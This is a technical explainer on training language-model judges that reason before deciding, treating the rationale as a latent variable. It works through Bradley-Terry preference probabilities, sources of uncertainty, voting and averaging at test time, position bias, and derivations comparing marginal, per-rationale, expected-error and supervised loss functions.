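# Marginalising over rationales when training LLM judges that reason before they decide

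## Judges that write a rationale before their verdict

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a prompt with one or more responses and judges which response is better, or how good each one is. Many judges write out some reasoning, called a rationale or chain of thought, before giving a verdict. The data that developers use to train them seldom include rationales and usually record only which answer people preferred. The judge therefore has no reference text to learn from for the rationale, which makes up nearly all of its output. One way to deal with this gap is to treat the rationale as an unobserved variable and average the judge's verdict over all the rationales it might have written, which statisticians call marginalisation.

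*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places judges at every stage of model development: they supply rewards during training, check answers when a model is in use, and score models on benchmarks. The best-known use is supplying rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the technique it is named after in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the reward model rates the language model's responses, and developers adjust the language model to make highly rated responses more likely. A judge can replace the reward model. It can also rank several answers to one question, so that a system can keep the one ranked highest. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards for reinforcement learning from rankings, because judges that reason are better suited to ranking than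 to giving absolute scores.

The older kind of reward model returns a single number with no written steps. Writing a rationale first can make a language model a much better judge, even without training. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to pick the better of two responses from a general instruction-following dataset. It agreed with the labels 52% of the time when it answered at once, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 68% of the time when it reasoned first. Reward models they trained on the same kind of data reached 73 to 74%. The remaining gap is why people train judges rather than only prompt them.

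### What the data record

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred one (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *RM-R1*). *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of annotators' reading behaviour, notes that developers collect comparisons rather than ratings partly because annotators agree more when they compare, though preferences remain highly subjective. One item in the study asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The annotator preferred a response with an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon to one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The label doesn't show whether the remark amused the annotator or counted against a response that won on other grounds.

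For each of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge the two responses on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They also asked each annotator to justify the judgment in one or two sentences. They kept the three judgments that agreed most, discarded the pair if even those three differed widely, and otherwise averaged them.

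Good written critiques are expensive to collect, and *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only a small fraction of preference data includes them. Of the 60,000 comparisons in its training mixture, 12,000 have a human critique, and all 12,000 come from the HelpSteer3 data. Some preference labels never had a human reason behind them. Whitehouse and colleagues created theirs by having a model answer a distorted version of the user's request and marking the result as the worse response.

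Short human justifications, where they exist, are evidence about what a good rationale should mention, but they are not examples of the text a judge has to produce. Under the annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators write one to three sentences on the dominant reason for a choice, while a judge may write several hundred words that set out criteria, check facts and compare the responses point by point. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains a reward model for systems that handle images as well as text, reports no significant gain from using concise human annotations directly as the text to imitate. Its developers had to expand the annotations first.

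### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a model needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities of preference. The standard rule dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. For rankings of more than two responses, *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) sets out the usual extension, the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses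 it reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Training minimises minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the gap is 1 in the right direction, 0.69 when there is no gap, and 1.31 when the gap is 1 in the wrong direction. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. This is 0.27 when the gap is 1 in the right direction and 0.73 when it is 1 in the wrong direction. Pairs that the model confidently gets right therefore have little effect on training, while pairs that it gets wrong continue to have a large effect.

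A conventional reward model computes the score r directly from the prompt and a response, with no random step. A judge that writes a rationale samples its words, so on another run it may write a different rationale and reach a different verdict.

### Three designs

To compare the designs, let x be everything the judge reads, z the rationale, y the verdict, and y* the verdict that matches the human label. (Many papers use y for a response instead.) The judge writes z with probability p(z|x), then gives verdict y with probability p(y|x,z), called the verdict probability.

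Mahan and colleagues give an example in which the input x consists of a prompt asking for two animal species that live in the ocean and two responses to it. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", and response B names sharks, whales and dolphins. One of their trained judges wrote a rationale z, a few paragraphs long, which noted that the user had asked for exactly two species and that B named three. It then gave the verdict y = A. An untrained model given the same x wrote a rationale that treated B's longer list as an advantage.

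A pairwise judge reads both responses, writes one rationale, and gives its verdict as a letter. The verdict probability is the probability that the model gives to the token "A" or "B" at the end. Reading both responses lets the judge compare them directly, but it can also lead to position bias, in which swapping the order of the responses changes the verdict.

A pointwise judge reads one response at a time and writes a rationale for each. It may end with a number, such as a score from 0 to 10, or answer a question such as "Is this response good?", in which case the probability of the token "Yes" can be the score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes an early system that uses this second method. The order of the responses cannot affect the scores, because the judge never sees two together. Judging ten responses takes only ten readings, while comparing every possible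 pair would take forty-five. However, each comparison depends on two independently written rationales, and the label only indicates which response should have scored higher.

A judge can also write its rationale z in words and leave the scoring to a score head, a small layer that turns a network's internal state into a number. The score head computes a score for each response from x and z together. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts these scores into p(y|x,z), which varies smoothly instead of depending on a letter or number written as text. *MM-RLHF* and *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both use this design.

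### Four ideas from statistics and machine learning

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model includes but the data do not record. The rationale is latent because the dataset does not record what it should have been, although anyone can read it once the judge has written it. The Bradley-Terry score is also unobserved, so it is often called latent utility. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) concerns "latent reasoning", in which a judge replaces most of its written words with continuous internal states. This is a way to make judges faster, and is separate from averaging over unrecorded text.

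The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions q and p over rationales, it is the average, under q, of log q(z) − log p(z). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two possible rationales, q gives each probability 0.5, and p gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence from q to p is then 0.51, while the divergence from p to q is 0.37, so the order matters. Training often includes a KL penalty that keeps the judge close to the model it started from. In the theory of latent variables, the divergence measures the error introduced by sampling rationales from a convenient distribution instead of the correct one.

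Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given text by raising the log probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a judge with a rationale to copy, the loss is −log p(z|x) − log p(y*|x,z), where the first term covers the rationale z and the second covers the verdict y*. The method is stable and simple, but it needs a supplied rationale. Developers usually get one from a stronger model, or from the judge's own output after discarding samples that ended in the wrong verdict.

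The score-function gradient needs no text to copy. It needs only a reward R(z) for whatever the judge happened to write. The obstacle is that sampling words is a discrete step, so one cannot ask how the reward would change if a word changed slightly. One can ask how the average reward would change if the probabilities changed. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇ E[R(z)] = E[R(z) ∇ log p(z|x)],

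provided that R does not itself depend on the weights under training. In practice a developer samples a few rationales, and for each one nudges the model to make that text more likely in proportion to its reward. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled text reduces the noise and leaves the average unchanged, since the expected gradient of log p is zero.

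Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the mean reward of a group of samples as its baseline. The judge writes several rationales for the same input, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a rationale earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and three out of four lead to the right verdict, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful rationale then gets an advantage of +0.58, and the failed one gets −1.73. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and usually adds a KL penalty. Li and colleagues point out that when every rationale in a group fails, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true when every rationale succeeds.

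### From borrowed rationales to latent ones

Developers made the first language-model judges by prompting a strong general model, with no special training. In 2024 several groups began to train judges and reward models with written reasoning. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from other language models to the preference data, and Mahan and colleagues trained judges on rationales from a stronger model or from the judge itself. In 2025 much of this work moved to reinforcement learning. *J1* and *RM-R1* both reward a judge for reaching the labelled verdict and let it find rationales that lead to that verdict. Since late 2025, other work has started from the probability of the label and explicitly treated the rationale as latent. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) do this for pointwise judges in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*,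 and Lee and colleagues do it for a judge with a score head. Lee and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, who trained a model to extract rationales from a text based on how well those rationales supported a later prediction.

Requirements on the rationale differ across the three periods, and the difference matters more for judges than for models that solve mathematics problems, for example. A model that reasons badly about a hard equation will rarely reach the right answer, but a judge that reasons badly about two responses will still pick the preferred one about half the time. Suppose the label in the ocean example is A. One rationale notices that the user asked for two species, while another praises A for facts it does not contain, and both end in A. A reward for the right verdict scores them equally, and Li and colleagues warn that training can reinforce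 unreliable critiques in this way. Supervised fine-tuning could favour the sound rationale, but only if someone had already written or chosen it. The data label only the verdict, a single letter, so a training method has to specify how that label should train the several hundred words before it.

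## The preference probability as an average over rationales

A judge that reasons before it decides writes in a fixed order, first the rationale z and then the verdict y. The probability of a particular rationale, p(z|x), is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each conditional on x and on the tokens before it. Multiplying it by the verdict probability gives the probability of getting that rationale and that verdict on one run:

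p(z, y|x) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

The judge writes exactly one rationale per run, so the different routes to verdict y exclude one another and their probabilities add up:

P(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

This sum is the preference probability, an average of the verdict probabilities weighted by how often the judge writes each rationale. For the prompt that asked for two ocean species, a judge might write a rationale that mentions the limit of two on 70% of its runs and then pick response A with probability 0.95. On the other 30%, it might write one that praises the longer list and then pick A with probability 0.10. Its preference probability for A would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695.

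### What the formula assumes

The derivation uses only the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds for any autoregressive judge, meaning one that writes one token at a time and conditions each token on the text so far. It does not depend on the human label or on whether the rationale makes sense. The formula holds even for a judge that ignores its own rationale, since p(y|x,z) is then the same for every z and equals the average. The formula is therefore not evidence that the rationale causes the verdict.

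The preference probability depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution over next tokens when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the judge always takes the most probable token, so only one rationale remains and the average has a single term. Whitehouse and colleagues train their judges on rationales sampled at temperature 1 but by default test them with greedy decoding, so a judge's preference probability in training is a different quantity from the one behind its main test results. Temperature also changes the probability of the verdict token, so a verdict with probability 0.73 at temperature 1 has probability 0.88 at temperature 0.5.

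The preference probability can also differ from the probability that the same model would give if told to answer immediately, because that instruction changes x. The untrained Llama model that Mahan and colleagues tested agreed with the labels far more often when it reasoned first.

The sum has too many terms to compute exactly. For most of the pairwise judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained, rationale length settled at around 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 strings of that length, so any estimate of P(y|x) has to come from a sample of them.

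### Two judges with the same preference probability

Two judges each write one of two rationales with equal probability. Judge 1 gives the right verdict with probability 0.98 after its first rationale and 0.02 after its second. Judge 2 gives the right verdict with probability 0.5 after either. The preference probability of the right verdict for Judge 1 is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5, the same as for Judge 2.

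Running each judge many times and recording only the verdicts will never distinguish them. Judge 1's uncertainty comes from which rationale it happens to write, and once it has written one, it is nearly certain of its verdict. Judge 2 still gives each verdict a probability of about one half after writing its rationale.

The variance of the verdict makes this precise. Count a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and write p_z for the probability of the right verdict after rationale z. A variable that equals 1 with probability P has variance P(1 − P), and the law of total variance splits that into two parts:

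P(1 − P) = E_z[p_z(1 − p_z)] + Var_z(p_z).

The term E_z[p_z(1 − p_z)] measures doubt within rationales, which is the uncertainty left after the judge has written its reasoning. The term Var_z(p_z) measures doubt between rationales, which is how much the verdict depends on which rationale the judge sampled. For Judge 1, the doubt within rationales is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Its two verdict probabilities each lie 0.48 from their mean, so the doubt between rationales is 0.48² = 0.2304.

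| | Preference probability | Doubt within rationales | Doubt between rationales | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.5 | 0.0196 | 0.2304 | 0.25 |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Sampling a judge's verdict twice from the same rationale measures the split without access to any probabilities. Judge 1 gives the same verdict both times on 96% of such trials, and Judge 2 on 50%. If each verdict instead comes from a fresh rationale, each judge gives the same verdict twice half the time.

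The split matters when someone reads a judge's confidence from a single run. A single run of Judge 2 gives the correct preference probability, 0.5, while a single run of Judge 1 gives 0.98 or 0.02. Some training losses also penalise Judge 1 much more heavily than Judge 2. None of this depends on whether people disagree about the two responses. Both judges would still have a preference probability of 0.5 even if every annotator preferred the same response.

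### Where the doubt lies in real judges

Some current judges resemble Judge 1, at least in giving one verdict nearly all the probability once they have written their reasoning. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had language models check factual claims against supplied evidence and choose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. The output format required a reasoning field before the verdict field. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Xu recorded the probability of the verdict token in 279 responses. The median was 1.000 and the minimum was 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, the judge chose "supported" or "refuted" although the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, and in none of the 57 was the "conflicting" verdict among the twenty most probable tokens. Xu's explanation is that the written reasoning already commits to a verdict,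 which the verdict token only repeats.

At a verdict probability of 0.99998, the variance within a rationale is 0.00002. If such a judge has any real doubt about a claim, nearly all of it must appear as differences in the verdict from one rationale to another. Xu used only one response per claim, so those differences cannot be estimated from this measurement. The measurement also covers only one model on a four-way fact-checking task, where the gap between verdicts may be wider than in a close comparison of two chat responses.

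In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the same tendency in preference judgments, but in a weaker form. They prompted untrained judges with and without a request for a brief explanation before the verdict, and recorded the probabilities of the verdict tokens on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two standard sets of human-labelled comparisons. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured the standard deviation of the verdict distribution, with the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a two-way choice has a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

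When the judge had to name the better response, reasoning first reduced GPT-4o's average standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 on RewardBench and from 0.114 to 0.012 on MT-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.318 to 0.215 on RewardBench and from 0.331 to 0.186 on MT-Bench. The spread also narrowed in every setting where the judges gave scores instead. After reasoning, GPT-4o is therefore about as certain as Xu's judge, but the small Llama model is less certain. A standard deviation of 0.215 on every item would mean a verdict probability of about 0.95, but the model is probably close to certain on some items and unsure on others.

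Wang and colleagues generated one greedy rationale per item, so they measured the uncertainty within that rationale but not between rationales. Their numbers therefore cannot show that reasoning makes a judge more certain overall. They suggest that the initial uncertainty disappears because the model commits to one particular line of reasoning. This fits the decomposition well, since another sample might have committed the model to a different line.

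The narrowing also reduced accuracy in many cases. When judges scored responses and the researchers used the mean of the score distribution, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench, scoring one response at a time, was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. In direct choices between two responses, however, reasoning helped everywhere except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent, though on hard comparisons a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved. Wang and colleagues compared one rationale with none, so their result is no argument against averaging over many.

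High verdict probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the token probability of "A" with how often A was the better response, over 490 pairs. A was better in 61% of the pairs in the group where the probability averaged 0.98, and in 31% of those in the group where it averaged 0.03. Asking the judge to write down a probability worked better. In the top group, the written probabilities averaged 0.88 and A was better 76% of the time.

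Such overconfidence can arise in two ways. A single verdict probability may overstate the preference probability, as Judge 1's 0.98 does. The preference probability itself may also be too extreme, because the judge reaches the same wrong verdict through every rationale it writes. Averaging over rationales corrects only the first problem.

### Estimating the preference probability at test time

The simplest way to estimate P(y|x) is to sample K rationales, each ending in a sampled verdict, and take the fraction that end in y. This vote share equals P(y|x) on average, with variance P(1 − P)/K. When P is 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 rationales.

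The mean verdict probability uses the same rationales but replaces each counted verdict with its probability:

P̂(y|x) = (1/K) Σ_k p(y|x,z_k).

This estimate is also right on average, and its variance is only Var_z(p_z)/K because it removes the variance caused by doubt within rationales. For Judge 2, a single rationale gives the exact answer. For Judge 1, 93 rationales give the same precision as a vote share from 100. Using verdict probabilities requires no extra text, only access to the model's token probabilities. But it saves many samples only if the judge is still unsure after reasoning, which almost never happens with a judge like the one Xu measured.

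A majority vote picks the letter with more votes and discards the margin. If each run samples its letter according to the verdict probability, the vote share converges to the mean, P(y|x), so with enough samples the majority shows whether P(y|x) is above one half. If each run instead votes for its more probable letter, the majority can contradict the mean. Suppose three equally likely rationales give A the probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. A wins this vote two to one, but the mean is 0.40, which favours B. More samples will not resolve the conflict, because this kind of vote estimates the share of rationales that favour A, which is two thirds. The conflict disappears when every verdict probability is close to 0 or 1.

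Using a single greedy rationale takes the least compute but estimates neither quantity. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may lead to an unrepresentative rationale. For example, a judge might write one stock rationale in favour of B on 30% of sampled runs and hundreds of differently worded rationales in favour of A on the rest. Greedy decoding could then produce the stock rationale every time, even though P(A|x) is about 0.7.

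A majority vote improves accuracy on comparisons where P(y*|x) is above 0.5 and lowers it where P(y*|x) is below 0.5. If P(y*|x) is 0.6, one sampled rationale gives the right verdict 60% of the time and a majority of nine gives it 73% of the time. If P(y*|x) is 0.4, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can succeed on problems a model usually gets wrong, provided that the wrong answers are scattered and the right ones agree. This can help a model solve arithmetic problems, but it can't help a judge with two possible verdicts, because all of the judge's wrong answers to a comparison are the same.

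With unlimited samples, a judge's majority-vote accuracy equals the share of comparisons on which P(y*|x) exceeds one half. This can be lower than the accuracy of a single sample. For example, if P(y*|x) is 0.9 on 60% of comparisons and 0.3 on the other 40%, the verdict from one sampled rationale is right 66% of the time, but a majority vote over very many rationales is right only 60% of the time.

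### Gains from more samples

In practice the gains have often been small. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge that reads all the responses together, writes out principles and critiques, and scores each response from 1 to 10. They sampled at temperature 0.5 and summed each response's scores over several runs. The table shows their overall result across several reward-model benchmarks and Whitehouse and colleagues' result on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with comparisons where one answer can be verified as correct. The two papers' figures are not comparable.

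| Judge | One greedy rationale | One sampled rationale | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, trained judge, 27B | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, baseline judge, 27B | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, pairwise, 8B | 59.8 | – | – | 61.3 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, pairwise, 70B | 69.6 | – | – | 70.4 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, pointwise, 8B | 54.5 | 55.8 | – | 60.4 |
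| Whitehouse and colleagues, pointwise, 70B | 57.8 | 57.9 | – | 70.0 |

The size of these gains depends heavily on the starting point. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.1 points from 32 samples, measured from one sampled rationale. One greedy rationale recovers 2.0 of those points with no extra compute, which leaves a gain of 1.1 points for 32 times the work. For their baseline judge, eight votes did slightly worse than one greedy rationale. Weighting the votes by token probability raised the score to 68.1, just above greedy, which suggests that this judge's token probabilities still carried some useful uncertainty after each rationale.

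These gains are also indirect evidence that different rationales lead to different verdict probabilities. If the probabilities were all the same, a large vote would almost always return the greedy verdict, and accuracy would hardly change. In the pairwise judges of Whitehouse and colleagues, most of the gain came from problems with checkable answers. The 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.6% on mathematics but only from 60.3% to 60.6% on human preferences. A plausible reason is that mistakes in checking a calculation vary from run to run, while a judge that misreads what people like tends to do so every time.

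The pointwise judges gained far more, up to 12 points, partly because averaging removes most ties. A judge that scores each response can give both the same score, and a tie cannot count as correct. On the checkable part of PPE, the greedy scores tied on 9.4% of comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 13.7% for the larger one, whereas averages of 32 scores seldom tie. Averaging scores can also pick a different winner from averaging verdicts. If three runs give A the scores 8, 8 and 2 and give B three 7s, A wins two of the three runs but B has the higher average.

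Liu and colleagues did better by training a second model to predict which of the judge's outputs were correct and counting only the half it rated highest. With 32 samples, this reached 72.8. The result no longer estimates P(y|x), because the selection changes how much each rationale counts.

With rationales of 500 tokens, averaging over 32 samples takes 16,000 tokens per comparison. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which covers reasoning tasks in general rather than judges, describes the same linear growth in compute and notes that accuracy often levels off or even falls as samples increase. A judge that supplies rewards during training has to repeat this sampling many times. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the strongest judges sample long critiques many times and therefore account for a large part of the compute in each reinforcement learning step.

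### Reading a probability from the verdict tokens

The verdict probability requires some care to extract, because a language model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. It may write the letter with or without a leading space, or write something else entirely. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) handles this for yes-or-no verdicts by collecting all the tokens that express each verdict and renormalising over them. For a choice between A and B, with q(v) the probability of token v at the verdict position, the same formula is

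p(A|x,z) = Σ_{v in V_A} q(v) / [Σ_{v in V_A} q(v) + Σ_{v in V_B} q(v)],

where V_A and V_B are the sets of tokens that express A and B. If the A tokens have total probability 0.60 and the B tokens 0.20, the renormalised probability of A is 0.75. Some commercial interfaces reveal only the twenty most probable tokens, so the losing verdict may be missing from the list altogether.

To read the verdict's probability, one first has to find the token position where the verdict appears. Xu initially told the judge to answer with a single letter, but the letter was not always the first token. When it was, the most likely alternatives were punctuation marks and fragments of words. The other three verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion. Renormalising over the four letters therefore gives the chosen one a probability of almost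 exactly 1.

With several rationales, the order of renormalising and averaging can change the answer. Suppose that after one rationale the tokens for A and B have probabilities 0.80 and 0.10, and after another they have 0.02 and 0.08, with the remaining 0.90 on text that is not a verdict. Renormalising after each rationale and then averaging gives A a probability of 0.54. Averaging first and then renormalising gives 0.82, because the second rationale rarely leads to a valid verdict and so gets little weight. Either figure can be reasonable, but they apply to different procedures. A developer who samples whole outputs and discards the invalid ones would get 0.82, while 0.54 corresponds to a judge that must choose A or B after every rationale.

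### Averaging over both response orders

For a pairwise judge, x includes the order of the two responses. The human label does not depend on that order, so a developer can average it out just like the rationale:

P̄(A) = ½ P(A | A shown first) + ½ P(A | A shown second).

Using both response orders need not double the computation, because generating four rationales in each order takes as much as generating eight in one order. Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before sampling each rationale, which averages over orders and rationales together.

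As with the rationales, it helps to average the probabilities before deciding. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reason and then choose between A, B and a tie, once with the responses in each order. Taking the most probable verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench. Averaging the two distributions first and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts contradict each other, combining them produces a tie, which scores half a point, whereas the averaged probabilities still show which preference was stronger. However, picking a winner in these cases is sometimes badly wrong, and the squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265.

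Averaging over both orders of the responses removes only the errors that favour the other response when the order is swapped. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on eight preference benchmarks, reading the verdicts from the models' final layer. Averaging over both orders raised mean accuracy from 0.577 to 0.625 and improved results on seven of the eight benchmarks. It lowered accuracy from 0.483 to 0.456 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response is designed to look better on the surface. The judges' position bias had partly hidden their bias towards longer answers, which averaging then exposed in full.

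The decomposition also makes position bias harder to measure. The usual test swaps the responses and counts how often the verdict changes. With greedy decoding on the checkable part of PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the verdict changed on 36.8% of comparisons for their 8-billion-parameter judge and 21.9% for the larger one. But a swap changes the input, which usually changes the rationale as well. A judge like Judge 1 that had no preference for either position could still reverse itself on half of all swaps because it wrote the other rationale. To isolate position bias, one has to compare the preference probabilities in the two orders, each averaged over many rationales. Whitehouse and colleagues' judges became more consistent across orders as the number of samples grew, which fits this account.

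### Rationales that never reach a verdict

The probabilities of A and B sum to one only if every rationale ends in a verdict, and some do not. The judge may run out of tokens, fail to follow the required format, or refuse to answer. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, includes a condition with a ten-token limit. Models that always reason before answering use all ten tokens on reasoning and never produce a verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues allow up to 4,096 tokens, which is ample for rationales of about 500 tokens.

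In general P(A|x) + P(B|x) + P(no verdict|x) = 1, and a developer has to decide how to handle the runs that give no verdict. If ten runs give five verdicts for A, three for B and two truncated rationales, the estimate for A is 0.50 with the failed runs in the denominator and 0.625 without them. Dropping failed runs is harmless if they occur at random, but it distorts the estimate if failure depends on the verdict the judge would have reached. For example, a judge might need a long check to discover that response A contains an error. The length limit would then cut off mostly rationales that would have favoured B, and the remaining ones would make A look better than the judge's full reasoning would have.

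Rerunning the judge until it gives a usable answer has the same effect as dropping the failures, since only the successful runs count. Xu avoids this by retrying only after a network or server error, never because of an unwanted or unreadable verdict, and by keeping failed outputs in the denominator. Another option is to cut the rationale off at the limit, add the opening of the answer format, and read the verdict probabilities at that point. Every run then yields a number, but for truncated runs that number is based on an unfinished rationale.

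## Four loss functions and how they differ

A judge that writes a rationale z before its verdict can learn from the labelled verdict y* through any of four loss functions:

marginal loss = −log P(y*|x) = −log Σ_z p(z|x) p(y*|x,z)

per-rationale log loss = −Σ_z p(z|x) log p(y*|x,z)

expected-error loss = 1 − P(y*|x)

joint loss = −log p(z*|x) − log p(y*|x,z*), where z* is a rationale that someone has supplied.

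The marginal loss averages the verdict probabilities over rationales and then takes the log. The per-rationale log loss takes the log of the verdict probability for each rationale and then averages. The expected-error loss has no log and equals the probability that one run of the judge ends in the wrong verdict.

The marginal, per-rationale and expected-error losses need only labelled comparisons, because the judge writes the rationales itself. A developer can estimate the expected error by running the judge and marking each verdict right or wrong. The per-rationale log loss also requires the probability of the labelled verdict after each rationale, even when the judge chose the other verdict.

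The joint loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss, so it needs a written rationale for every comparison. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) had an existing reasoning model judge each comparison several times, discarded the attempts that contradicted the label and kept the longest of the rest. Nearly all of a joint loss comes from the rationale. If each token of a 500-token rationale contributes 0.5 on average, the rationale contributes 250, while a verdict with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69. The judge therefore learns mostly to write like the source of its rationales. The joint loss is never smaller than the marginal loss, because the probability of one rationale together with y* is one term of the sum P(y*|x).

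The two judges from the previous section show how the losses differ. Judge 1 has two equally likely rationales and assigns y* a probability of 0.98 after one and 0.02 after the other. Judge 2 assigns y* a probability of 0.5 after either of its rationales.

| | Marginal loss | Per-rationale log loss | Expected-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.693 | 1.966 | 0.5 |
| Judge 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

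For Judge 1, the average of −log 0.98 (0.020) and −log 0.02 (3.912) is 1.966. The marginal loss and the expected-error loss depend on the judge only through P(y*|x), which is 0.5 for both judges, so each loss has the same value for both.

### Why the per-rationale log loss is larger

As before, p_z is the probability of the right verdict after rationale z, and P is short for P(y*|x). For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_z/P and averaging over rationales gives

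E_z[log p_z] − log P ≤ E_z[p_z]/P − 1 = 0,

because P is by definition the average of p_z. The per-rationale log loss is therefore at least as large as the marginal loss. The two are equal only when every rationale the judge might write leads to the same verdict probability. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any concave function, not just the log.

Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the gap. The rationale posterior, the distribution of rationales on runs that end in y*, is

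p(z|x,y*) = p(z|x) p_z / P.

Taking logs and rearranging, log p(z|x) − log p(z|x,y*) = log P − log p_z. Averaged over rationales from p(z|x), the left side is the KL divergence from p(z|x) to the rationale posterior, and the right side is the per-rationale log loss minus the marginal loss. So

per-rationale log loss = marginal loss + KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x,y*)).

This is a special case of a variational bound in which the rationales may come from another distribution. For Judge 1, the posterior probabilities of the two rationales are 0.98 and 0.02, so the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.02) = 1.273, which is the gap between 1.966 and 0.693. For Judge 2, the posterior equals p(z|x), so the gap is zero.

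The per-rationale log loss is thus the marginal loss plus a penalty on doubt between rationales. The penalty can be very large for judges that are nearly certain once they have written their reasoning. Xu measured the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b gives to losing verdicts and found them to be below one in ten billion. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on 90% of its runs and gives the right verdict a probability of one in ten billion on the other 10%. Its marginal loss is 0.105, and its per-rationale log loss is 2.3.

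*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in models that solve mathematics problems. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with the probability of the reference answer as its reward, the average log probability per answer token was −1.97 with the log taken for each rationale separately, and −1.32 with the log taken after averaging over 32 rationales. When the reward was the log probability, the figures were −0.79 and −0.68. Training on the per-rationale log loss therefore left a gap of 0.11 instead of 0.65. Both gaps are slight underestimates, because the log of an average over 32 samples is too low on average.

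### What each loss changes in the judge

Applying the identity behind the score-function gradient, ∇p = p ∇ log p, to each term of the sum P(y*|x) gives

∇P = Σ_z p(z|x) p_z [∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p_z].

The gradient of −log P is −∇P/P, and dividing the weights p(z|x) p_z by P turns them into the rationale posterior:

∇ marginal loss = −E_{z ~ p(z|x,y*)} [∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p(y*|x,z)].

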